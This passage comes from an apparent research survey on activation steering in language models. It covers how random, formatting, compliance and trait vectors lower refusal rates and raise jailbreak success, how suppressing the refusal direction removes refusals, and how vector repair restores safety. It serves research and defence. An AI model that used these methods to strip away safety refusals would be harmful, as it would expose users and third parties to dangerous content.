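Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives them another chance to reject a harmful request. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered model refused. In the table, "original" reasoning is what the model wrote without steering, and "steered" reasoning is what it wrote under steering.

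| Reasoning before the answer | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39–43% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Steered | Yes | 94% |
| Steered | No | 48% |

The original reasoning made steering less effective. Compliance was 70% when the model answered without reasoning. The original reasoning lowered it to 39%, a drop of about 1.3 in log-odds, while steered reasoning raised it to 94%, an increase of about 1.9. Similarly, Bigelow and colleagues found that the text in a model's context and a steering vector both shifted the same log-odds.

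Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust to interventions on activations alone, but this holds only when the model has written its reasoning without steering. Steering the model throughout also changes the reasoning, and compliance then reached 94%. The evidence from written reasoning therefore gives the blocking claim little support in this model.

The rates are the highest among the settings tried and come from one small model. A safety classifier labeled the answers. Its labels matched human labels on 86% of a 50-answer test set, but they didn't measure whether the answers were coherent. The researchers also didn't test whether the model's written reasons caused it to refuse or comply.

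In a separate test without steering, Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the beginning of its reasoning and let it continue. When this text described a harmless request as incriminating, the model refused in all seven cases. When the text described a harmful request that the model normally refused as excusable, the model complied in six of ten cases, and in five of ten in a repeat test.

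## What steering for harmless purposes does to refusals

Most people steer models for ordinary purposes, such as getting answers in a certain language, producing valid JSON (a structured data format) or reducing needless refusals. Several research teams have steered chat models for such purposes and then asked them for harmful material. If safety training made models resist steering in general, a steering vector for writing style should leave their refusals intact.

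In most of these experiments, the steered models still refused most plainly harmful requests. But every team found that steering made models refuse somewhat less often, and the drop was usually larger when the request came inside a jailbreak prompt.

### Random directions and harmless concepts

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models in random directions. They tested Llama, Qwen and Falcon chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

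The study's most informative test steered the models in 1,000 random directions on every request, at strengths that did little damage to general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. The judge model counted incoherent and repetitive answers as safe, and human reviewers agreed with 94 of 100 answers it had labeled harmful. These rates therefore count answers that are both coherent and harmful, which refutes the blocking claim for these models and requests. The other 95% or so weren't necessarily refusals, because evasions and gibberish also counted as safe.

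Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 SAE features. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused. On average, the features produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, the same rate as random directions. On one request studied in more detail, the features produced harmful answers slightly more often than random directions did, but overall it seems to matter little which concept a feature represents.

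Harmful effects were common among the features but hard to predict. Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features made the model comply with at least one of the 100 harmful requests, but no feature worked on more than 35. A feature that worked on one category of request was not much more likely than others to work on a different category. A developer therefore can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a few harmful requests.

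### Why random steering raises the average

Random directions can raise the average rate of harmful answers even if they strengthen refusals as often as they weaken them. In the earlier example, the model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, for log-odds of −6.907. If half of all random directions add 4 to the log-odds and the other half subtract 4, the first half raise the rate to 5.2% and the second half lower it to almost zero. The average is then 2.6%, which is 26 times the original rate.

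In the random-steering experiment, the models complied with 0% of harmful requests before steering, so directions that strengthened refusals couldn't lower the rate further. The result therefore doesn't show that refusals are especially fragile. But random steering must still affect refusals considerably on some requests, which wouldn't happen if safety training had made the models insensitive to steering.

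Studies with higher starting rates do find harmless vectors that make models safer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that some vectors raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts by up to 57 percentage points, while others lowered it by up to 50.

### Steering for compliance and for JSON output

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examined two steering vectors that a developer might use. One made models more willing to answer harmless questions, and the other made them write JSON. Both worked. In Gemma-7B-it, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

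The models also refused fewer harmful requests from a test called SorryBench:

| Chat model | Refusals, unsteered | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 90% | 68% | 85% |

Under JSON steering, all three models kept more than 90% of their refusals. Compliance steering reduced refusals by anywhere from seven points in Llama-2 to 56 points in Llama-3.

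The refusal rates depend heavily on the judge. A smaller classifier counted only 25% of the unsteered Llama-3 model's answers as refusals, and 11% under compliance steering. A separate test of harmful answers supports the larger effect. On 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, compliance steering raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. JSON steering raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 11.5%, so even a formatting vector can produce harmful answers as well as reduce refusals.

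JSON steering is a better test of accidental harm than compliance steering. Xiong and colleagues computed the compliance vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers, so it is close to a vector against refusal, even though all the example requests were harmless. They also chose its strength using Llama-3, partly to get a low refusal rate on harmful SorryBench questions. This may help explain why Llama-3 lost so many refusals, and it makes the loss less accidental than the harmless example requests suggest.

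An automated attack that keeps rewording a request also worked better on the steered models. Against Llama-2, it succeeded on 77% of requests without steering, 95% with compliance steering and about 89% with JSON steering. Two other attacks also became more successful, but each was tested on only 50 requests. The success rate of one rose from 10% to 14% under JSON steering, a difference of two requests.

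### Plain requests and jailbreak prompts

Li and colleagues found a similar difference between plain requests and jailbreak prompts in six chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used pairs of multiple-choice answers to make steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 points. With simple jailbreak prompts, some vectors raised the rate by more than 30 points.

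A trait's meaning didn't always predict how steering toward it would affect jailbreaks. Steering toward sycophancy generally made them more successful, as one might expect from a trait that makes a model agreeable. But steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful, and the Qwen models also refused many more harmless requests. A drop in successful attacks can therefore mean that a model has become less willing to answer requests in general.

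In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four chat models. The aim was to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A safety classifier scored the models' answers to harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak prompt. The ranges in this table cover the five methods.

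| Chat model | Safe answers to plain requests, unsteered | Change with steering (points) | Safe answers to jailbreak prompts, unsteered | Change with steering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Someone who tested only plain requests would conclude that steering had barely affected safety. With jailbreak prompts, every method made every model less safe.

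Part of this difference follows from the starting rates. With difference-of-means steering, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3% to 7% on plain requests and from 45% to 73% on jailbreak prompts. These increases are similar in log-odds, at 0.9 and 1.2.

In Gemma, the same method cut unsafe answers to plain requests from 8% to 4%, a decrease of 0.7 in log-odds, but raised unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts from 40% to 56%, an increase of 0.6. A constant shift can't explain changes in opposite directions, so steering must have affected the two kinds of prompt differently.

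The high rate of safe answers to plain requests also isn't entirely due to safety training. Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests among the examples used to compute the vectors, and chose strengths that kept compliance with harmful requests low. They saw similar trends when they left out the refusal examples. Li and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues took neither precaution in their main tests, and the steered models still refused many plain requests.

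This partial resistance fits the threshold claim better than the blocking claim, because modest steering rarely overcomes a confident refusal. But these audits, like the summarization study, don't include base models, so they can't show how much of the resistance comes from safety training.

### Steering against hallucination

The SteeringSafety benchmark of Siu and colleagues summarizes the changes on every dataset outside the steering goal in a single number, which it calls entanglement:

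entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from canceling out, so entanglement measures how much the scores changed but not whether the model became safer. Suppose steering raises two scores by 1 point, lowers a third by 1 and lowers refusals of harmful requests by 9. The average of the squares is (1 + 1 + 1 + 81)/4 = 21, and its square root, the entanglement, is about 4.6. A developer who saw only this number would not know that the drop in refusals accounts for nearly all of it.

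Siu and colleagues found that successful steering against hallucination generally had small side effects, but Llama-3.1-8B was a serious exception. When they steered it to stop contradicting the text it had been given, it became partly jailbroken, agreed more with toxic statements about social groups and did worse on questions of everyday morality. This happened even with conditional steering, which applies the vector only to some inputs to limit side effects.

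Steering against hallucination also changed the models' political answers, making Gemma-2-2B more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B more right-leaning. Harmless steering can therefore disturb behaviors other than refusal, and these side effects are hard to predict from a vector's purpose. Reasoning scores changed much less, so a steered model may have become less safe even if it still does well on ordinary benchmarks.

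### Overlap with the refusal direction

A harmless vector may weaken refusals because it happens to point partly against the refusal direction. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on how often one kind of jailbreak prompt succeeded. In five of the six models, cosine similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in this effect between vectors. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made the jailbreak succeed more often, and those that pointed toward it made it succeed less often. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, cosine similarity accounted for almost none of the variation.

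The relationship was steepest in the largest model, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But they used the same range of raw coefficients in every model, and Wu, Zhao and Chen found that this can make larger models look easier to steer.

To check whether overlap was the cause, Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. So overlap predicts most of the differences between vectors but directly causes only a small part of their effect.

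A two-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Suppose a vector changes the log-odds of a harmful answer by its dot product with the weights w = (0.1, 0.3). The vector (3, 4) then adds 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5. If the first coordinate is the refusal direction, removing it leaves 1.2, only a fifth less. But if vectors with a high first coordinate usually have a high second coordinate too, the first will still predict the total effect well. Li and colleagues suggest that the second coordinate could stand for other refusal directions, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found, or that later layers could restore the removed part.

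Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap with the refusal direction as the main cause of their results. The 30 SAE features that produced the most harmful answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with that direction. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The 30 features were therefore hardly more aligned with refusal than chance would predict.

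The two findings are compatible if overlap is one of several causes. Vectors for sycophancy or self-awareness come from questions about how an assistant should behave, so they can easily overlap with the refusal direction, and differences in that overlap can explain much of the variation between them. Random directions and features for unrelated concepts have almost no overlap, so any effect they have must have another cause. Perhaps they disrupt the computations that recognize a harmful request.

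If overlap were the whole explanation, reversing a vector should also reverse its effect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found roughly this pattern in two Qwen models, where most of the damage came from steering in the positive direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering in either direction made most kinds of attack more successful. This is some evidence of a more general disturbance, but it isn't conclusive because the figures average over three traits. One trait could have weakened refusals in one direction and another trait in the other. Few attacks succeeded without steering, so any strengthening of refusals would barely have lowered the averages.

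### Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones

Steering could also work earlier in the process, by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless. Xiong and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using activations from any layer. They suggest that refusal may work like a threshold on such a classifier's score, w · h.

For example, suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and the model refuses when the score is above 10. A harmful request with the activation (12, 5) scores 7.2 + 4 = 11.2, so the model refuses. Adding a formatting vector of (−3, 0), which has nothing to do with harm, moves the activation to (9, 5). This lowers the score by 1.8 to 9.4, and the model answers. The model would still refuse a request that scored 15, since the vector would lower its score only to 13.2, which would explain why many refusals survive.

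To look for this effect, Xiong and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions. Compliance steering moved about 61% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a dividing line, and JSON steering moved 58%. But in the Llama-3 model they plotted, compliance steering cut refusals by 56 points and JSON steering by only three, so crossing the line is a poor predictor of whether the model will comply. The plotting method, t-SNE, also distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues treat the plots as illustrations.

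Goyal and Daumé use a related argument to explain why steering helps jailbreak prompts most. They plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and found that harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones were. A vector against over-refusal makes the model more likely to answer requests in that region, including the disguised harmful ones. This could explain the Gemma result, in which responses became safer on plain requests and more dangerous on jailbreak prompts. However, the plot comes from a different model, and it doesn't test whether the activations' position causes the unsafe answers.

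Steering also seems to have its largest effect at the start of an answer. Xiong and colleagues found that the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models differed most over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that safety training also has most of its effect on those tokens. For example, a vector for JSON makes an answer more likely to open with a bracket, which leaves less probability for an apology. Once the answer has begun in that format, a model with shallow safety training may be unlikely to switch to a refusal. This explanation doesn't require the vector to overlap with the refusal direction or to change how the model represents the request.

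### Repairing the steering vector

If harmless steering weakens refusals, it may be possible to remove this side effect and keep the intended effect, for example by including harmful requests when computing the vector. Xiong and colleagues computed a second compliance vector from a mixture of harmless requests with compliant answers and harmful requests with refusals. With this vector, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 5% of plain harmful requests. In the same comparison, the rate was 36% with the original compliance vector and 4% without steering. It refused 1% of harmless requests with the second vector and 2% without steering.

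Li and Kasneci developed a method that repairs an existing vector. It searches for a direction b, of length 1, and removes the vector's component along it:

v\* = v − (b · v) b

The search is meant to restore refusals of harmful requests under two constraints. The model's output must stay close to what the original vector produces on prompts related to the trait, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. Earlier attempts removed the known refusal direction, but this method learns which direction to remove.

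They tested it on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows how often harmful requests produced unsafe answers, averaged over the three traits and seven settings. One setting used plain requests, and the other six each used a different attack. The rate for the worst combination of trait and setting is in parentheses.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
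|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Repaired vector | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The repaired vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering and brought Llama to within one point of its unsteered rate. They also improved safety against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search. Removing the known refusal direction helped much less, which is consistent with the earlier result from Li and colleagues.

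The repaired vectors' effect on the target behavior was 105% of the original vectors' effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed. On harmless requests worded to sound dangerous, repair increased refusals by up to about four points compared with the original vectors.

Both constraints are necessary. For one vector in Llama, Li and Kasneci repeated the search without them. Attack success fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the trait became weaker than it was without steering. Removing more than one direction didn't help much. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions reduced attack success by another two points but weakened the intended effect by more than half.

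Li and Kasneci show that a developer can avoid most of the loss of safety while keeping most of the benefit of steering. They conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. Their figures don't quite show that the damage came from a separate part of the original vector, though, because removing a learned direction can also add a push toward refusal.

Suppose the first coordinate measures movement away from refusal and the second measures the intended trait. The vector v = (0, 4) has no effect on refusal, so it contains nothing harmful to remove. If the search returns b = (0.96, 0.28), then b · v is 1.12 and the repaired vector, v − 1.12b, is approximately (−1.08, 3.69). It keeps 92% of the intended effect but also pushes toward refusal. Something similar probably happened in the Qwen models, where the repaired vectors lowered attack success below its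 unsteered rate.

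## Base and instruction-tuned models under the same intervention

The studies of harmful steering described so far didn't compare chat models with their base versions. No known study has applied the same vector, at the same relative strength and with the same prompt, to a base model and its chat version and then counted coherent harmful answers. The closest is *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which tested Olmo 3. It found that vectors for malice and sycophancy taken from the base model still steered the model after all of post-training, although the DPO stage weakened the effect. On harmless tasks, chat models are usually at least as easy to steer as their base models.

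### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison would use the same steering vector, relative strength and prompt for both models, so that only the weights differ. It would also test steering with each model's own vector and steering toward a harmless target, such as sentiment.

Giving base and chat models the same prompt is difficult because chat models use special markers around each message, which many base models can't interpret. The base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeats the instruction or writes nonsense when given its chat version's format, while a small Qwen 1.5 base model handles the format well. Wording also affects refusal rates. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests after a bare prompt but all of them when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant. A difference in prompts could easily be mistaken for an effect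 of safety training.

Base models often fail to do what a prompt asks. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models choose a software tool for each request. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B named the right tool 92% of the time, and the base version 3%. Writing the opening of the answer for the base model didn't help. A base model that can't handle ordinary requests will also give little usable harmful advice, even if it is easy to steer.

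The two versions also start from different rates of harmful output. The Llama 2 base model in Qi and colleagues' study gave harmful answers to most harmful instructions without any steering, so the threshold claim is true almost by definition for such requests. A better test would use neutral prompts, on which both versions start near zero, or compare how quickly the log-odds of harmful output change with steering strength in each version.

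Finally, some base models have already had a form of post-training. Xu (2026) points out in *From Geometry to Behavior* that Qwen 2.5's developers mixed instruction data into pretraining, while Gemma 2's developers kept the two separate. But Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, so its base version isn't free of safety measures.

### Refusal in base models

Some base models often refuse harmful requests. In 2024 tests on 100 such requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may include its refusals. LLaMA 1's training text is older, but its base model also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short, and in some it replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do the task, while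 its chat version gave long moral explanations. Both kinds of reply count as refusals when refusals are measured by counting stock phrases.

In the same experiments, adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. Suppressing the direction ended nearly all refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but not in LLaMA 1, where refusal may not depend on a single direction.

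*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines transfer the other way, from base to post-trained models. The table shows how often three versions of Llama 3.1 8B refused 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Requests and intervention | Base model | SFT model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unsteered | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own refusal direction suppressed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
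| Harmful, base model's direction suppressed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, unsteered | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own refusal direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

Post-training changed which direction controls refusal without making refusal harder to control. Intervening on the chat model with its own direction cuts refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while using the base model's direction cuts them only to 95%. Someone who tried only the base model's direction might therefore wrongly conclude that safety training blocks the intervention.

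Du and colleagues conclude that base-model refusal directions transfer poorly. The SFT model is a partial exception, because the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, a higher rate than in the base model itself. The SFT and chat models were trained separately from the same base model, on different data, so the table doesn't show how refusal developed from one training stage to the next.

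It may seem odd that chat-model directions work in base models when the reverse often fails. One possible explanation is that post-training adds new machinery for refusal beside the old. Suppose the base model reads refusal with the weights (0.5, 0) and has the refusal vector (4, 0), while the chat model reads it with (0.1, 0.5) and has the vector (4, 4). The effect on the log-odds of refusal is the dot product of weights and vector:

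| Vector | Effect in the base model | Effect in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's (4, 0) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Chat model's (4, 4) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The chat model's vector still includes the part that the base model reads, but the base model's vector lacks the part that post-training added.

In one respect, the Llama results are evidence against the hypothesis. Suppressing the base model's own direction removed only four of its 21 refusals, whereas the same intervention in the chat model removed 97 of 98. Post-training made refusals much more common and far more dependent on one direction. But Du and colleagues counted refusal phrases at the start of each answer, so their results don't show how many of the answers without those phrases were harmful.

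### Malice and sycophancy across Olmo 3's training stages

Moskvoretskii and colleagues come much closer to testing harmful outputs. They used the persona-vector method to compute vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humor at many points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. They then added these vectors to the finished base model and to its versions after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. They scaled each vector to the typical length of the steered model's activations, so its strength relative to those activations stayed the same across versions.

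The models answered 20 neutral questions, ten times each, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. A malicious answer to a question about a neighbor's lost wallet, for example, might suggest keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. The outcome was the steered score minus the unsteered score.

The base model's vectors still steered the fully trained chat model. Even vectors from very early in pretraining did so, though they pointed in quite different directions from the final ones (the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with them). Post-training evidently had not erased or replaced the malice direction the way it replaced Llama's refusal direction. Du and colleagues describe earlier work with a similar result for toxicity, in which DPO left toxicity-promoting vectors in place and taught the model to bypass them.

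After SFT, the model became harder to steer toward rudeness but easier to steer toward malice, sycophancy and humor. The effects of steering toward malice and sycophancy dropped only after DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced them slightly further. DPO therefore made the model less responsive to a malice vector at a fixed strength, as the threshold claim predicts. But the vector still had an effect, which counts against the blocking claim.

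Olmo 3's SFT stage includes refusal training, but it didn't reduce steering toward malice. The coverage claim may explain this, because a question about a lost wallet isn't a harmful request. DPO compares whole answers, so it can lower the probability of a malicious answer to a harmless question. The early drop in rudeness may have little to do with safety, because the SFT examples are generally polite. Ordinary training in a polite style could make insults harder to induce, which also supports a doubt about Braun and colleagues' toxicity result.

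Malice may have risen after SFT because the prompt changed. The base model was given third-person scenarios about a character named Alex, while the later versions answered questions in their usual chat format. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest instead that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that can't explain the rise, because every vector in this comparison came from a base checkpoint. The change of prompt could also hide some loss of steerability between the base model and the SFT version. It can't explain the drop from SFT to DPO, because both versions used the chat format.

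The drop in sycophancy is harder to interpret than the drop in malice. Olmo 3 agrees with users more often after DPO even without steering, which leaves less room for steering to increase sycophancy. If the unsteered score rose from 20 to 45 while the steered score stayed at 80, the measured effect would fall from 60 to 35, even though the steered model was as sycophantic as before. This problem is less likely to affect malice, because any unsteered version is unlikely to answer an ordinary question maliciously.

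The experiment applied each trait's vector at only one strength, so it can't show whether DPO lowered the starting log-odds or the slope. The average scores also don't show what share of answers were both coherent and malicious, though the researchers chose strengths that kept the text coherent. Humor, the one harmless trait, is a weak control because the base model had barely developed a usable humor vector by the end of pretraining. A follow-up could fix much of this with little extra work by giving the chat versions the same scenarios about Alex and steering every version at several strengths.

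### True or false, formats and self-descriptions

The remaining paired studies concern harmless outputs, so they can show only whether post-training changes steerability in general.

The cleanest of these comparisons comes from Du and colleagues, who steered Llama 3.1 8B's judgments of whether simple statements were true. Each prompt included four worked examples, which base models can follow, so the base and chat models received the same input. The base model's own truthfulness vector moved its answers by 0.61 to 0.83 of the largest possible change, depending on the set of statements, and moved the chat model's answers by 0.66 to 0.90. Steering moved the chat model's answers further than the base model's on four of the six sets and slightly less far on the other two. The chat model's own vector worked about as well as the base model's.

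Post-training therefore left truthfulness steering nearly unchanged, although the same researchers found that post-training replaced the refusal direction. The truthfulness test used the same vector and raw coefficient in both versions of the model. A similar test could work for harm, with a few neutral worked examples in place of a chat format. However, the answers were only "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the truthfulness test didn't measure the quality of longer text.

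*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reports that steering vectors from the Llama 2 base model transferred well to the chat model, and that the two models' vectors were most similar in a band of layers in the first half of the network.

Stolfo and colleagues took vectors for instructions such as writing in lowercase or in JSON from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that they made the base versions follow these instructions more often. In the 2B model they worked better than the base model's own vectors, and in the 9B model a chat-model vector for conciseness shortened the base model's answers. A base model that barely responds to its own vector may therefore just have a poor vector, and could respond well to one from its chat version. A comparison that steers each version only with its own vector cannot rule this out.

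The Assistant Axis, which measures how much a chat model is acting as its usual self, also affects base models. Lu and colleagues computed it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and sorted 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. Steering toward the assistant led to more completions about therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer about people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

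Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona draws on helpful human characters that the base model had already learned. If so, part of what keeps a chat model harmless may already be present in the base model, before safety training. But they measured only self-descriptions and didn't test whether steering a base model away from the assistant persona makes it more harmful.

### A direction that base models have but may not use

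Xu's study of seven model pairs makes the strongest case that instruction tuning connects directions to behavior. The vector came from the difference between prompts that ask for a literal explanation and prompts that ask for an analogy. Xu could compute such a vector in every base model, but steering with it didn't always produce analogies. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the quality of its analogy, its fluency and how well it addressed the question. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

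score = 3 / (1/analogy + 1/fluency + 1/relevance)

The table gives the best steered score for each model and the highest cosine similarity between the two versions' vectors at any pair of layers.

| Model pair | Base model | Chat model | Similarity of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 |
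| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 |

Xu describes the direction as having more effect on the behavior of base models that saw more instruction data, with no effect in Gemma 2's base models, some in Llama's, and nearly as much in Qwen's as in the chat versions. The similarity of the vectors fits this pattern less well, because Llama has the lowest similarity but a middling gap in scores.

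The scores are a poor measure of steerability. Gemma 2's base models scored about 1.2 for relevance in every condition. With that score, even perfect marks for analogy and prose would give an overall score of only 3/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.83) = 2.43, which is lower than every chat model's score. The scores also include whatever quality the model had without steering. The Qwen 2.5 14B chat model scored 2.98 on the test questions without steering, so the vector may have contributed little to the steered base model's 3.05. Xu acknowledges that Gemma's failure to follow instructions can't be fully separated from a failure to respond to the vector.

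Xu also compared the models without a judge, by calculating the KL divergence between each model's steered and unsteered predictions. It peaked at 0.094 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and never exceeded 0.018 in the base version, so the vector did change the base model's predictions less. But in the 32B Qwen chat model the divergence was only 0.004. Xu takes the low value in Gemma as a sign that the vector isn't connected to the output, and the even lower value in Qwen as a sign that it already is. Because low divergence can be interpreted either way, it can't settle the question. Stolfo and colleagues' success with vectors from chat models suggests that steering Gemma's base models with the chat versions' analogy vectors would be a better test.

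### Switching between tools

Tool choice gives a clearer outcome, because a steered model either names the target tool or doesn't. Wu and colleagues computed the mean activation for each tool in each model, then steered the model by adding a multiple of the difference between two tools' means. The higher of the two strengths in the table adds the full difference for that model, which makes the strengths reasonably comparable across versions. The table shows how many of 60 attempts switched the call to the intended tool when the model had five tools to choose from.

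| Model | Base, lower strength | Chat, lower strength | Base, higher strength | Chat, higher strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 50 | 46 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48 | 59 | 58 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 55 | 45 | 58 |

The chat model switched more often in every row. Weak instruction following by the base models explains only part of the gap. Another comparison used a longer list of 15 tools and counted only requests for which the unsteered model named the right tool. Steering still switched 58% of calls in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B and 26% in its base version. For Llama, the figures were 60% and 46%. In a separate test, very strong steering also lowered the Gemma base model's success rate from 80% to 65%, while the chat model's stayed at 100%.

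There were exceptions on a list of real airline tools. The base version of Gemma 3 27B switched tools 97% of the time and its chat version 77%, counted by a looser rule that checks only the start of the tool's name. The two Llama versions tied. Each result comes from 30 pairs of tools, and the vectors were built partly from the test requests.

Wu and colleagues found one likely reason for the overall pattern. At the final layer, the chat models' steering directions aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times more closely than the base models' with the direction that makes the model write the target tool's name. A vector of the same length therefore changes the log-odds more in the chat models. But steering at the final layer works much like directly raising the probability of the name's first word, so the finding may not extend to longer outputs, such as a page of advice.

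### Less steerable or more?

Post-training could make a harmful answer less likely before steering but also increase the effect of each unit of steering. In the earlier worked example, safety training raised the steering strength needed to get harmful answers half of the time from 1.46 to 4.60. If post-training also multiplied the slope by 1.5 to 1.9, as the tool directions might suggest, the chat model would reach that rate at a strength of only 3.07 to 2.42. That is still higher than for the model without safety training, but well below the strength of 4 at which the chat model's text broke down. The slope would have to be 3.14 times as steep to cancel the effect of safety training.

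The paired studies don't support a general loss of steerability. Steering worked about equally well in base and chat models for true-or-false judgments, and usually better in chat models for tool choice. If chat models do resist steering toward harm, the cause is therefore more likely to be specific to harmful outputs. This strengthens the case that DPO caused the drop in malice observed after that training. However, that drop is the only such result, and it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model and its DPO recipe. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that their findings broadly hold for a second model, Apertus 8B.

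Post-training could well make models easier to steer toward harmful validation. Suppose it raises a model's rate of agreement with a false belief from 10% to 20% and the slope of its response to steering from 1.5 to 2.25. The base model would need a steering strength of 1.46 to reach 50% agreement, and the chat model only 0.62. Steering affects Olmo 3's sycophancy less after DPO, which seems to contradict this, but the smaller effect may only reflect a higher starting rate. Reporting the steered and unsteered scores separately for each stage would show which explanation is right.

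## Experiments that vary the safety training and then steer

A chat model differs from its base model in much more than safety training, so researchers can isolate the effect of safety training by training the same model in several ways and then steering each version. Two studies have done this for refusals, and they suggest that ordinary training can greatly change how often a model refuses and still leave it steerable. The clearest loss of steerability came from training a model while a vector was pushing against its refusals. Neither study steered models toward toxic text or harmful validation.

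### Three ways to teach refusal

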